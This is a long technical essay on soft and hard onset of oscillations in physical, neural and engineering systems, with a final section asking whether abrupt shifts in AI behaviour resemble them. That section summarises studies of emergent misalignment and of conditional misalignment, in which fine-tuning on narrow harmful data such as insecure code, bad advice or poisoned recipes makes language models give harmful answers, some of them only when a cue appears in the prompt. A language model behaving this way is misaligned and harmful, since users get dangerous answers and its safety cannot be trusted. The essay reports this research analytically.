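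*The Art of Grid Fields* describes how Arthur Winfree and the graduate student Eric Best predicted that a single pulse could stop the firing. If an experimenter delivers a weak pulse at successive points of the cycle, the timing of the later rhythm also moves through a full cycle. After a strong pulse, the later timing is nearly the same whenever the pulse arrives. Winfree and Best reasoned that one pattern cannot change smoothly into the other, so a pulse of some intermediate strength, delivered at the right moment, must leave the later timing undefined because it puts the system at a point with no rhythm to resume.

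If rest is unstable, as it is after a soft onset, such a pulse only pauses the oscillation, since the smallest disturbance restarts it. In the bistable range, rest is stable and the system returns to it from any state in a surrounding region, so the pulse doesn't have to be exact and the oscillation stays off. Best's simulations of the axon confirmed that a modest pulse in either direction could stop the firing permanently.

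In 1980 Rita Guttman, Stephen Lewis and John Rinzel tested the prediction on real axons. They placed the fibres in seawater with reduced calcium and passed a steady current just strong enough to cause repetitive firing. A brief added pulse of the right size, arriving at the right point in the cycle, stopped the firing, whether it raised or lowered the voltage. The voltage made a few shrinking oscillations and settled. Pulses at other times only shifted the rhythm. Since the steady current was the same before and after the pulse, the experiment shows directly that the axon had two stable states.

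Paydarfar, Forger and Clay (2001), in *Control of transitions between repetitive firing and quiescence by stochastic stimulation*, switched squid axons between rest and repetitive firing, then tested the effect of noise. They kept the axons at 10 °C in filtered seawater and replaced the fluid inside with a potassium solution that favours repetitive firing. A brief pulse started the firing. To stop it, they briefly held the voltage near its resting value, and the axon stayed quiet after they released it. Stopping the firing this way doesn't need precise timing, because it brings the voltage directly close to rest.

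For the noise test, the experimenters applied a randomly varying current for 1 to 10 seconds. The current averaged zero and imitated the small excitatory and inhibitory signals that nerve cells receive. Weak noise quickly stopped the firing and left only small oscillations near rest. Somewhat stronger noise made the axons alternate between quiet periods and single spikes or bursts of firing, and still stronger noise shortened the quiet periods. All seven axons that had two stable states behaved this way.

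Unequal barriers can explain this sequence. If the firing cycle passes close to the basin boundary at some point, weak noise can push the axon out of firing but not back in, while stronger noise can do both. In the textbook equation at μ = −0.1, noise starts the oscillation more easily than it stops it, but we can't assume from this that noise always favours oscillation.

In 1979 Jalife and Antzelevitch used a single well-timed pulse to stop sustained beating in heart tissue from dogs and kittens, though in a heart the state without beating is the dangerous one.

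### Stopping it without precise timing

The most reliable way to stop the oscillation is to lower the control parameter below the fold point. In the shock experiment, this means reducing the voltage from 2.16 volts to below about 2.08 volts. The hum then dies out whatever its phase, and the experimenter can slowly return the voltage to 2.16 volts without restarting the hum.

But the parameter has to stay low for long enough. If the textbook system is oscillating at μ = −0.1, an operator can stop it by lowering μ to −0.3 and then restoring it. The amplitude must fall from 0.94 to below 0.34 before μ returns, which takes about 11 time units, or just under two cycles. After a shorter dip, the oscillation grows back to full size. A deeper reduction can be shorter, because the amplitude falls slowly just below the fold point. At μ = −0.26, the same drop takes about 29 time units.

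Operators cannot always lower the parameter, because an engine has to deliver power and an aircraft has to keep flying. Coupling to a second oscillator can sometimes stop the oscillation instead. For example, connecting two humming Rijke tubes with a narrower tube can silence both. Manoj and colleagues also describe using a loudspeaker to play a tone at a different frequency from the hum. This can suppress the hum, but the pressure still fluctuates in time with the loudspeaker. In the bistable range, the tube should stay quiet after the loudspeaker stops if the remaining sound is inside the basin of silence. Above the Hopf point, the hum will return.

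### Hysteresis and lasting damage

*Shock-induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system* states that a shock can "irreversibly" redirect a system into another basin. In the Rijke tube, this is true only while the voltage stays in the bistable range. The ten sets of sweeps repeatedly took the tube into the hum and back to silence. Because of hysteresis, the experimenter has to lower the voltage past the Hopf point, to 0.18 volts below it, to end the hum. If the mesh's electrical resistance stays constant, the power there is about 15 percent lower than at the Hopf point.

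Lasting damage differs from hysteresis because it changes the system itself. If flutter cracks a wing, returning to the earlier air speed does not restore the wing's stiffness. According to a count cited by Leonov and Kuznetsov, flutter caused about 150 crashes of new aircraft models in German aviation between 1935 and 1943. Such damage can follow either a soft or a hard onset.

An experimenter can usually tell hysteresis from damage by repeating the sweep. With hysteresis alone, the oscillation starts and stops at the same two parameter values each time. If the second sweep gives different values, something else has changed, but the cause may be harmless, such as a tube that has not yet cooled down.

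## Can the type be known before the threshold is crossed?

An experimenter can often determine the type before the system reaches the Hopf point, but only from disturbances large enough for the nonlinear terms to matter. Very small disturbances show how close the Hopf point is, but not what happens beyond it.

If the equations are accurate, the type can be determined without an experiment from the sign of the first Lyapunov coefficient. *RG-Based Local Hopf Reduction and Slow-Manifold Reconstruction for Nonlinear Aeroelastic Systems* (2026) makes an equivalent calculation for a model wing with a movable control surface. The wing can flutter mainly through bending or mainly through the control surface, and each kind of flutter has its own cubic coefficient and therefore its own tendency towards soft or hard onset. Few real machines have equations accurate enough for this, so the type usually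 has to be determined from measurements.

### Why slower recovery does not show the type

Critical slowing down, the slower return to rest near a Hopf point, is the usual warning sign of an approaching bifurcation, but it looks the same before both types. *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* (2024) gives the standard equations for soft and hard onset, which differ in the sign of the cubic terms. These terms hardly affect a tiny disturbance, so it decays ten times more slowly at μ = −0.01 than at μ = −0.1, whichever type follows.

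The recovery rate does help rule out some other bifurcations. *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011) proves that before a Hopf bifurcation the rate falls in proportion to the distance from the threshold, while before a fold in which a resting state disappears it falls as the square root of that distance. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025) gives the same rules and notes that ecologists have used recovery rates to judge how close a system is to an abrupt shift.

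Researchers who cannot disturb a system often watch its natural fluctuations instead. As recovery slows, these fluctuations grow and successive measurements become more alike. But for weak noise of strength D, the variance in each direction is D/|μ| before both types of bifurcation, so it does not distinguish them either.

The warning is also less useful before a hard onset. It signals that the Hopf point is near, but a kick or noise can start the oscillation anywhere in the bistable range, and the decay of small disturbances does not change abruptly when the resting system enters that range. In the textbook equation r′ = μr + r³ − r⁵, the range begins at the fold point, μ = −0.25, where small disturbances halve in 2.8 time units. Recovery slows smoothly as μ rises through this value towards the Hopf point at μ = 0.

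### Reading the type from noise

Stronger noise carries more information, because it causes some fluctuations large enough for the cubic term to affect them. If the amplitude follows r′ = μr + βr³ apart from the noise, and the noise shakes the system equally in every direction, the probability of finding an amplitude r is proportional to

r exp[(μr²/2 + βr⁴/4)/D].

To find β, we can divide the measured probability by r, take the logarithm and plot it against r². If β is zero, the plot is straight. If β is positive, it bends upwards, because large fluctuations die out more slowly and so occur more often. An upward bend therefore means a hard onset, and a downward bend means a soft one.

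For example, when μ = −0.1 and D = 0.0002, the root-mean-square amplitude is only about 9 percent larger before a hard onset (β = 1) than before a soft one (β = −1). But the amplitude exceeds 0.15 about 0.9 percent of the time before the hard onset, compared with about 0.16 percent before the soft one. Most of the evidence of the type is therefore in rare, large fluctuations, and weak noise produces too few of them.

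*System Identification near a Hopf Bifurcation via the Noise-Induced Dynamics* (Lee, 2020) tested this method on a jet of helium and air flowing into still air. Such a jet can start to pulsate by itself as it speeds up. The control parameter was the Reynolds number, a measure of the jet's momentum relative to the effect of viscosity. A loudspeaker disturbed the jet with random noise at 19 strengths, and a hot wire recorded the speed of the flow.

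Lee used recordings of a jet at five Reynolds numbers between 738.5 and 755.3, where steady flow was the only stable state. Lee fitted an amplitude equation at each, then extended the trends in its coefficients to higher Reynolds numbers, allowing for the jet's own background noise, which starts the oscillation slightly early. The cubic coefficient was positive, which means a hard onset. Lee predicted a Hopf point at 782 and a fold point at 758, and the measured values were 787 and 757.

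In a second jet, with lighter gas, sweeps showed no hysteresis, so the onset looked soft, but the fitted cubic coefficient was again positive. Without background noise, the fitted equation has its fold point at 588 and Hopf point at 606. With the noise included, it predicts onset at 592, exactly the measured value. Since the measured amplitude also jumped at onset, Lee suggests that the Hopf and fold points are too close together to distinguish, and that background noise shrinks the hysteresis loop further.

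This may be right, but the size of the cubic coefficient depended heavily on the fit. It was between 0.8 and 2.1 when Lee included terms up to fifth order, and about 15 with terms up to ninth order. The sign did not change, but a steep soft onset remains possible.

The method has also identified clearer soft onsets. Lee predicted that a Rijke tube heated by a flame would begin to hum when the flame was 26.9 percent of the way along the tube, and the hum began between 26.7 and 27.3 percent. The method doesn't need a loudspeaker if the system is noisy enough by itself. *Early detection of self-sustained low-frequency flow oscillations over an airfoil* uses the turbulence around a wing near stall as the noise, and finds that the lift begins to oscillate through a soft onset.

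Both of Lee's jets also showed two peaks in the distribution of amplitudes before they reached the predicted fold point. The same happens in the textbook equation at μ = −0.27, where rest is the only stable state but noise with D = 0.015 produces peaks at amplitudes of about 0.27 and 0.76. The noise repeatedly pushes the system to amplitudes where weak damping lets it stay for a while. Two peaks close to the fold point are therefore a sign that a bistable range is near, but do not prove that the system has entered it.

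### Testing with larger kicks

A kick takes the system to a large amplitude directly, so the experimenter does not have to wait for a rare fluctuation. Lim and Epureanu (2011), in *Forecasting a class of bifurcations*, measure how fast the motion after a kick dies away at each amplitude. They take the amplitudes r₋ and r₊ shortly before and after a chosen moment, a time 2Δt apart, and calculate the growth rate

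λ = (ln r₊ − ln r₋)/2Δt.

λ is negative while the motion is dying away. The decay is fastest just after the kick if the onset will be soft, and speeds up as the amplitude approaches zero if it will be hard.

Measurements at two values of μ can give the whole diagram. They show how λ at a given amplitude changes with μ, and extending that line to λ = 0 gives the parameter value at which a limit cycle has this amplitude. In the soft and hard textbook equations, raising μ from −0.5 to −0.4 raises every growth rate by 0.1, which leads to these predictions:

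| Amplitude | Hard onset: λ at μ = −0.5 | Hard onset: μ of predicted cycle | Soft onset: λ at μ = −0.5 | Soft onset: μ of predicted cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.42 | −0.08 | −0.59 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.99 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | −0.35 | −0.15 | −1.31 | 0.81 |

For the hard system, the predicted cycles trace out the unstable branch, the fold point and the start of the large stable branch. Both sets of measurements come from below the fold point, where every kick dies out, so the test cannot set off the oscillation. Lim and Epureanu simulated this equation only at values of μ between −2 and −1, and still located the fold point at −0.25.

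But the kick has to be large enough. At μ = −0.1 and an amplitude of 0.05, λ is about −0.098 before the hard onset and −0.103 before the soft one, a difference that measurement noise could easily hide. At an amplitude of 0.2, the values are −0.06 and −0.14.

Lim and Epureanu also tested the method on an aluminium beam clamped at one end. A sensor measured the vibration, and actuators bent the beam according to a formula with cubic and fifth-order terms, which could produce either type of onset. The method assumes that the control parameter changes only the linear damping, not the nonlinear terms. The formula guaranteed this for the beam, but it may not be true of other systems. In the jet with hard onset, the fifth-order coefficient shrank by about 40 percent between the lowest and highest Reynolds numbers in Lee's fit.

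Aircraft engineers have applied the idea to whirl flutter, in which a propeller and its mounting wobble together. *Sliding-Window Matrix Pencil Method for Whirl Flutter Bifurcation Analysis* reconstructs the bifurcation diagram of a model propeller from two simulations below the flutter speed. *Predicting Whirl Flutter Bifurcations Using Machine Learning* (2024) trains two machine-learning methods on diagrams for a similar model, whose onset is soft or hard depending on its cubic stiffness. They learn how the amplitude varies with forward speed at different values of that stiffness. This could save computing time for a known model, but it is a different task from recognising the type of bifurcation in a recording of an unfamiliar machine.

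### Holding a system on its unstable cycle

Control-based continuation uses feedback to hold a real system on its unstable limit cycle and follow that cycle as the control parameter changes. The feedback needs almost no force because the cycle exists even without it, much as a hand needs only tiny movements to balance a broom that is already upright.

Lee, Barton and Renson (2020), in *Reduced-order modelling of flutter oscillations using normal forms and scientific machine learning*, describe a version for a wing that can move up and down and change its angle. The experimenter first chooses a target cycle, which is a closed loop on a plot of height against angle. The procedure is then:

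1. Sensors measure the wing's height and angle. These give its distance from the centre of the plot and its phase, meaning its position around the loop.
2. The controller compares this distance with that of the target at the same phase and applies a force that depends on the difference. It repeats this until the wing settles into a steady cycle.
3. A computer compares the settled cycle with the target. If they differ, the controller is still pushing, so the wing would not follow this cycle by itself.
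4. The computer adjusts the target and repeats the first three steps until the two cycles agree and the force almost vanishes. The wing is then on one of its own limit cycles.
5. The experimenter changes the wind speed slightly and starts again from the latest target.

The controller compares phases rather than times because disturbances in the air change the frequency of a fluttering wing. A target that moved at a preset rate would soon be out of phase with the wing.

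The amplitude equation shows why the mismatch is a useful guide. At μ = −0.1, the unstable cycle has a radius of 0.336. If we add a control term −(r − R), where R is the target radius, the system settles at 0.294 for a target of 0.30 and at 0.419 for a target of 0.40. The settled radius equals the target only at R = 0.336, where the control term is zero, so the control stabilises the cycle without moving it.

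*Control based bifurcation analysis for experiments* (2008) used control-based continuation to follow the unstable cycle of a simulated friction oscillator. *Experimental continuation of periodic orbits through a fold* (Sieber, Gonzalez-Buelga and colleagues, 2008) applied the method to a real pendulum whose pivot moved up and down, and followed its rotations through a fold onto the unstable branch. *Control-based continuation* (2015) proposes a way to estimate each cycle's stability from measurements.

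Tartaruga, Barton and colleagues (2019), in *Experimental bifurcation analysis of a wing profile*, applied the method to flutter in a wind tunnel at the University of Bristol. The wing began to flutter when the wind speed rose just past 24 metres per second, and it kept fluttering until the speed fell to just above 16. Between these speeds, an electromagnetic shaker kept the wing in smaller oscillations that it could not sustain by itself. Turbulence prevented the control force from vanishing, so the experimenters chose the target with the smallest mismatch.

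At about 17.5 metres per second, the experimenters switched the controller off in repeated trials. The wing went to the large oscillation in roughly 70 percent of them and to rest in the others. Since every trial started from nearly the same cycle, this split is good evidence that the cycle lay close to the boundary between the two basins of attraction.

Lee, Barton and Renson (2022), in *Modelling of physical systems with a Hopf bifurcation using mechanistic models*, fitted the textbook equation to measurements from a Bristol flutter rig. They used four stable cycles at wind speeds from 14.9 to 17.3 metres per second and three unstable ones from 14.9 to 16.5. A neural network helped convert the equation's circular cycles into the distorted ones they had measured. The fit gave a Hopf point of 17.67 metres per second, slightly above every measured wind speed, and a fold point of 14.66. The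 fold estimate is less secure because it moved noticeably when they left out one of the stable cycles. They chose an equation with hard onset in advance, so the fit estimates the two points but does not test whether the onset is hard or soft.

Control-based continuation gives the most direct evidence of an unstable cycle, but it requires a suitable actuator and a system already in the bistable range, because the cycle does not exist below the fold point. An unstable cycle can coexist with rest even when the onset is soft, as an earlier example showed. To establish a hard onset, the experimenter therefore has to follow the cycle towards the Hopf point and check that its amplitude shrinks to zero.

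### False jumps and false loops

Many experimenters determine the type simply by sweeping the control parameter up and down, but a soft onset can produce both an apparent jump and an apparent loop. Consider

r′ = μr − 0.01r³.

The soft system's settled amplitude is 10√μ, which equals 1 at μ = 0.01. The textbook system with hard onset also has an amplitude of 1.00 there, so raising μ from 0 to 0.01 in one step produces the same jump in both. Lowering μ again distinguishes them, because the soft system comes to rest at μ = 0, while the hard one keeps oscillating until μ = −0.25. Smaller upward steps would also distinguish them, since the soft system's amplitude is only 0.1 at μ = 0.0001, but noise and drift limit how small the steps can be.

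A kick test might not help with such a weak cubic term. At μ = −0.1 and an amplitude of 0.2, the growth rate is −0.1004, so a 1 percent measurement error could make the onset look hard. The return sweep avoids this problem. *Nonlinear Dynamics, Volume 1* describes a wing that began to flutter at 11.5 metres per second in a wind tunnel. The experimenters found no hysteresis when they raised and then lowered the wind speed, which agreed with the soft onset in their model.

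As an earlier section showed, a continuous sweep can trace a false loop through a soft onset. This loop closes as the sweep slows, while a true loop keeps a definite width. Suppose background noise has left a soft system, r′ = μr − r³, with an amplitude of 0.001 at μ = 0. If μ then rises by 0.001 per time unit, the oscillation reaches an amplitude of 0.05 only at μ = 0.088. If the sweep is 100 times slower, it reaches that amplitude at μ = 0.0088, so the delay is ten times smaller.

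In *Subcritical Hopf Bifurcations in the FitzHugh-Nagumo Model*, Sehgal and Foulkes (2020) simulated spiral waves like those that can travel through heart tissue. The tip of such a wave can move in a circle, called rigid rotation, or trace a more complicated, petal-shaped path, called meandering. In a frame of reference that moves with the tip, rigid rotation is an equilibrium and meandering is a limit cycle. Sehgal and Foulkes changed one parameter in steps, starting each simulation from the final state of the one before, and found a hysteresis loop that widened rather than narrowed as the steps became smaller.

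| Step size | Switch on the way up | Switch on the way down | Width of loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.602 | 0.586 | 0.016 |
| 0.0005 | 0.6195 | 0.587 | 0.0325 |
| 0.0002 | 0.6618 | 0.589 | 0.0728 |

They suggest that each parameter step disturbs the wave slightly, and that larger steps start the meandering too early. The widest loop would then be the most accurate. But part of that loop could also be false. Once a simulation seemed to have settled into rigid rotation, they moved to the next parameter value after only 50 more time steps. Just past a Hopf point, a small disturbance takes a long time to grow, and smaller parameter steps create smaller disturbances. Rigid rotation could therefore have seemed stable at values where it was not. A much longer simulation at a single value, such as 0.63, would help decide between these explanations.

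Their kick test is better evidence that two states coexist. At a parameter value of 0.595, inside all three loops, kicks of size 0.1 and 0.5 did not turn rigid rotation into meandering, but a kick of size 1.0 did. No kick they tried turned meandering back into rigid rotation.

### What small disturbances cannot reveal

The cubic term changes the recovery rate by a fraction of about βr²/|μ|, so halving a disturbance reduces the change to a quarter. With β = ±1, μ = −0.1 and a measurement error of 1 percent, the amplitude must exceed about 0.03 before the sign of β can be detected. As the amplitude approaches zero, recordings from soft and hard systems with the same eigenvalues become identical.

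Even a correct value of β describes only the region close to rest. The earlier example

r′ = μr − 0.15r³ + 0.9r⁵ − r⁷

has a soft onset, and at amplitudes up to 0.32 its damping grows stronger as the amplitude increases. An experimenter who used only kicks below this size would correctly predict a soft onset. But at μ = −0.02, where rest is stable, a kick beyond 0.63 starts a lasting oscillation with an amplitude of 0.77.

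## Which type do abrupt shifts in AI behaviour resemble?

Nobody has yet measured whether the best-known abrupt shifts in AI behaviour have a soft or a hard onset. Two simplified systems do have the coexisting stable states typical of a hard onset. One is a language model that repeatedly reads its own averaged output, and the other is a small network whose training penalises large weights.

### Translating the terms

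A language model is a program that takes a text, the prompt, and predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. It produces an answer by repeating this step. The predictions depend on the model's weights, often billions of numbers, which training adjusts to fit example texts. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

The control parameter could be the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data, the strength of a steering vector (a fixed vector that researchers add to the model's internal state while it runs), or the sampling temperature T. The model gives each token a score z, and the token's probability is proportional to e^(z/T), so a low temperature almost always yields the top-scoring token, while a high one spreads the probability more evenly.

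Researchers usually measure how often an AI behaviour occurs, such as the percentage of harmful answers to a fixed list of questions, rather than an amplitude. This percentage generally doesn't oscillate, so most of these shifts have no limit cycle and no Hopf point. As with Hopf bifurcations, though, the behaviour can either grow from zero or jump, and there may be two stable states at one setting.

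Hysteresis also requires a system to retain some of its earlier state. In the Rijke tube, this is mainly the sound already in the pipe. When a model with fixed weights receives a fresh prompt, it retains nothing from earlier runs, so the probabilities of its answers depend only on the current steering strength and temperature. A sweep up and a sweep down must therefore give the same curve, however steep it is. Hysteresis is possible only if the weights or the output carry over from one setting to the next.

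| What the experimenter changes | What carries over | Can the path matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful data, with a fresh copy of the model each time | Nothing | No |
| Share of harmful data, with training continued on the same copy | The weights | Yes |
| Steering strength or temperature, with a fresh prompt each time | Nothing | No |
| Steering strength or temperature, while the model reads its own output | The output | Yes |

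The number of training steps measures time, so it is not a control parameter. A training curve is like a recording of the tube at a single heater power, and such a recording can rise suddenly after either type of onset. Suppose the frequency x of a behaviour obeys x′ = x(1 − x) during training. Starting from one in a million, x takes 11.6 time units to reach 10 percent and only 4.4 more to reach 90 percent. The curve stays near zero for a long time and then rises abruptly, even though x = 1 is the only stable state.

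The comparison may not hold. Near a Hopf point, one amplitude is enough to describe the motion however many variables the system has, but nobody has proved anything similar for a language model during fine-tuning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight harmful behaviours separately and finds that models with similar overall rates can differ widely in which behaviours have changed. The share of harmful data is also a crude measure. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), sorting examples into benign and malign is too simple to explain which of them cause the harm. Physicists reserve "phase transition" for a change that becomes sharp in a suitable limit, such as that of a very large system, so a steep curve is not enough to show one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends looking for an order parameter, a number that is small on one side of the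 transition and large on the other. The most convincing order parameter measures something inside the network, separate from the behaviour being explained.

### Three criteria

A shift resembles a hard onset if the settled state jumps at some value of the control parameter, two stable states coexist over a range of values, and the state follows a different path when the parameter rises than when it falls. To test for coexistence, an experimenter could take one model that has the behaviour and one that lacks it, train both on the same mixture of data until they stop changing, and check whether they still differ.

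A jump alone is weak evidence, partly because the scoring method can create one. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as misaligned if another language model rates its alignment with human values below 30 out of 100 and its coherence above 50. Suppose every answer is coherent, the alignment scores have a standard deviation of 10, and their average falls at a constant rate from 90 to 10. The share of answers counted as misaligned rises from zero to only 2 percent by the time the average reaches 50, then to 98 percent by the time it reaches 10.

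A choice between fixed options can also produce steps. If two answers have scores that differ by Δ, the probability of the first is

1/(1 + e^(−Δ/T)).

Suppose steering raises Δ from −0.5 to 0.5. At T = 1, the probability rises from 0.38 to 0.62. At T = 0.1, it rises much more sharply, from 0.007 to 0.993. But at either T, each value of Δ gives only one probability, so there is no second state, and lowering Δ retraces the same curve.

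Frising and Balcells (2025) reported such steps in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*. They gave the model Llama 3.3 70B ten statements, five typical of extraverts and five of introverts, and told it to select the five that best fitted its persona. As they strengthened a steering vector for extraversion, the selection changed in steps at unevenly spaced strengths. They had expected steps because the options are discrete. The same vectors had only limited influence on open-ended answers, so the steps are weak evidence of how steering changes a model's behaviour in general.

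### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears in a language model after fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow set of harmful or faulty examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the same effect in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on incorrect advice in several fields. Correct advice in the same fields did not produce it, so fine-tuning alone does not cause it.

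Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, found that a model can shift abruptly from aligned to misaligned behaviour during training. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and left the model's original weights fixed. In its simplest form, the adapter changes a weight matrix by the product of two vectors. The shift came with a peak in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training examples push on the weights, and a sudden turn in the direction of the adapter's vectors.

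Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, compared the distribution of a model's answers at different points in training and estimated how much of the difference came from particular properties, such as alignment or wordiness. They described each property in plain English, had another language model score it, and used the scores as order parameters. The behaviour changed later in training than the peak in the gradient norm indicated.

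In both studies, the abrupt change happens over training steps while the data stays fixed. The studies therefore show how quickly a model changes during training, but not whether its settled behaviour would jump as the share of harmful data increased.

Rao and colleagues later questioned how robust the abrupt change is. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and asked it eight harmless questions 50 times each at intervals during training. The percentage of misaligned answers rose steeply soon after training began, so they reproduced the effect. But the gradient norm had no clear peak except one near step 200, which they consider spurious.

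To look for sudden turns, they compared the adapter's vector at each step with its values five steps earlier and five steps later. If the vector is moving in a straight line, the differences to the earlier and later values point in opposite directions, and the cosine of the angle between them is −1. If the vector turns straight back, the cosine is +1. In the first round of training, the cosine peaked near step 200, but the peak did not match the changes in the rate of misaligned answers. When they switched to safe advice and then back to risky advice, the cosine rose and fell many times, whether the model was becoming more or less misaligned.

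The results also depended on superficial features of the data, such as the length of the safe answers, which strongly affected what happened when Rao and colleagues tried to undo the misalignment. They conclude that emergent misalignment exists but is more brittle than earlier work suggested. Their evidence comes from one base model and mostly from one kind of advice. It shows that the reported signatures are not general markers of the change, but it does not rule out a sharp transition in the models Turner and colleagues trained.

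Studies that vary the share of incorrect data are closer to a real test, because that share is a control parameter. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) varies it in coding, finance, health and law to find how much incorrect data a model can tolerate before its performance or safety collapses. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that broad misalignment depends on the share of incorrect data.

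*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes training GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of recipes. Recipes for fish dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, made up 10, 20 or 30 percent of the mixture, and the rest were ordinary recipes for other dishes. Both models gave misaligned answers more often as the share of harmful recipes increased. Three values are too few to distinguish a gradual increase from a jump, and the experiment didn't test for hysteresis. That would require continuing to train the same copy of the model while the share rose and then fell.

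The misaligned answers appeared mainly when a question contained cues related to the harmful recipes. Without such cues, the model could seem harmless. Both kinds of answer come from the same weights, so the model is in a single trained state, not one of two coexisting states, and its answers depend on the prompt.

### Sudden generalisation in small networks

Small networks sometimes fit their training examples quickly but fail on new ones for a long time, until their accuracy on the new ones suddenly rises. Researchers call this grokking. A common test is addition on a clock with p hours, where p is prime. On a 13-hour clock, for example, 9 + 7 = 3. The network trains on some of the p² possible sums and is tested on the rest.

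Physicists call a transition first-order if some quantity jumps from one value to another, as the density of water does when it boils. First-order transitions often show hysteresis, so they are the nearest counterpart to a hard onset. In a continuous transition, the quantity grows from zero, as it does in a soft onset.

An early theory by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, treats grokking as first-order. The control parameters are the amount of data, the noise in training and the width of the network, and time plays no part. In one of their two models, the network has to learn a function that depends on a single direction in its input. The order parameter Φ measures how well a neuron, one of the network's basic units, lines up with this direction. The theory combines the control parameters into one number,

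u = n²σₐ²/(σ⁴dN),

where n is the number of training examples, d the number of inputs, N the number of neurons, σ² the strength of the noise and σₐ² a measure of the typical size of the output weights. Below u ≈ 30.2, the most probable value of Φ is zero. At that threshold, values near +1 and −1 become equally probable, while the values in between stay improbable. A neuron therefore jumps to the new direction instead of turning towards it gradually.

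Rubin and colleagues checked this on sets of 200 trained networks. With 3,000 examples, 150 inputs, 700 neurons and σₐ² = 8/700, the formula gives a threshold of σ² = 0.18. As they scaled up the networks, a sharp transition developed around that value.

The theory meets the three criteria only in part. The coexisting states belong to individual neurons within one network, some switched and others not, and the network as a whole can change more gradually. In the calculation for clock addition, neurons start to switch at σ² = 0.227, and by σ² = 0.175 the error has fallen by only 30 percent. The theory also assumes that training lasts long enough that the network's starting point no longer affects the result, so it cannot predict hysteresis.

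Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, tested clock addition more directly. Their control parameter was the fraction of all sums that the network saw in training. For each fraction and each p, they trained 50 networks from different random starting weights. As an order parameter, they compared the variation along the five strongest directions of the network's internal activity with that along all the others. This measure increases when the activity becomes concentrated in a few patterns, as happens when a network learns the rule.

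As p increased, the rise in this order parameter became steeper and narrowed around a fraction of about 0.4. The largest differences between networks also kept growing with p, whereas in a smooth change they should level off. A model in which these differences grow without limit fitted the data much better than one in which they level off. This is good evidence that the transition is not just a steep but smooth curve, although Bi and colleagues tested only one simple version of the smooth alternative.

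Bi and colleagues could not determine whether the transition is first-order or continuous. For the two largest values of p, one statistic turned negative, as it can in a first-order transition. But if two states coexisted, the results from the 50 networks should have formed two peaks near the threshold, as the heated tube's did in its bistable range, and they formed only one. Every network was trained from scratch, so the experiment could not show hysteresis.

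### A network that stays trapped

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, did find hysteresis, but in a much simpler network. It had three layers, 170 weights and no nonlinear units, and its data contained two features to learn. The control parameter β is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Each feature has strength η in the data, and the network uses it with strength λ. For each feature, the training loss is the sum of an error, ½(λ − η)², and a penalty proportional to βλ^(2/3).

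Near λ = 0, increasing λ raises the penalty more than it lowers the error, so a network that does not use the feature will not start using it. If β is small, there is also a stable state with λ near η, which disappears at a fold point as β increases.

The network departs from the textbook picture in one way, because the state with λ = 0 stays stable for every β above zero. Lowering the penalty therefore never forces the network to learn the feature. In this respect the network resembles Keldysh's flutter model, in which rest never loses stability. Only noise can move the network out of the λ = 0 state. This noise comes from training on small random batches of examples, which makes the weights jitter.

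Ersoy and Wiesner trained a network with β above the fold point for the weaker feature, so that it learned only the stronger one. They then lowered β to 0.32, where a network does better overall by using both. The network still used only the stronger feature for about 5,500 passes through the data, then abruptly learned the weaker one. A network trained from random weights at the same β learned both in about 10 passes. For thousands of passes, therefore, the features a network used at β = 0.32 depended on whether it had first been trained at a higher β.

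The waiting time also depended on the noise as Kramers's formula predicts. Its logarithm increased linearly with the ratio of the batch size to the learning rate (the size of each training step). This ratio is inversely proportional to the noise strength. The barrier inferred from the slope was about 0.15, whereas the lowest barrier calculated directly was about 0.003. The researchers attribute the difference to the many directions in which the weights can move.

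The experiment shows that hysteresis can produce a delay like the one in grokking, but not that it causes grokking in ordinary training. Ersoy and Wiesner put the network into the trapped state before every delayed run, but ordinary training starts from random weights. They report preliminary evidence of similar transitions in nonlinear networks. They also cite Zhang and colleagues, who found no barrier of the kind Rubin and colleagues had proposed. Zhang and colleagues instead compared grokking to the slow settling of glass.

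### A language model that reads its own output

The clearest bifurcations in a language model come from Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*. In ordinary text generation, the program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Jones fed back an average instead. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding. If token i has embedding eᵢ and probability pᵢ(x) when the current input is x, the next input is

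F(x) = Σ pᵢ(x)eᵢ.

The prompt stays the same and each new average replaces the last one, so the text does not get longer. The model and prompt therefore define a fixed rule that turns one list of numbers into the next. Some recent reasoning methods also feed back averages of this kind, but in those methods the text gets longer.

Jones mainly studied Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights and embeddings of 896 numbers. The control parameters were the temperature and the strength α of a steering vector. Jones made this vector by subtracting the model's average internal state after eight neutral sentences from its average after eight philosophical ones. At α = 0.07, the added vector is 7 percent of the size of a typical internal state. Depending on the settings, the loop settles into a repeating cycle of text or behaves chaotically.

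Because the loop moves in steps, multipliers replace eigenvalues. A multiplier is the factor by which a small deviation grows or shrinks over one full cycle, and a cycle is stable if all its multipliers are smaller than 1 in size. When a multiplier reaches +1, the cycle is at a fold point. When it reaches −1, the cycle is replaced by one with twice as many steps, a change called period doubling. The counterpart of a Hopf point would be a pair of complex multipliers reaching size 1. Jones lists no such point for this loop.

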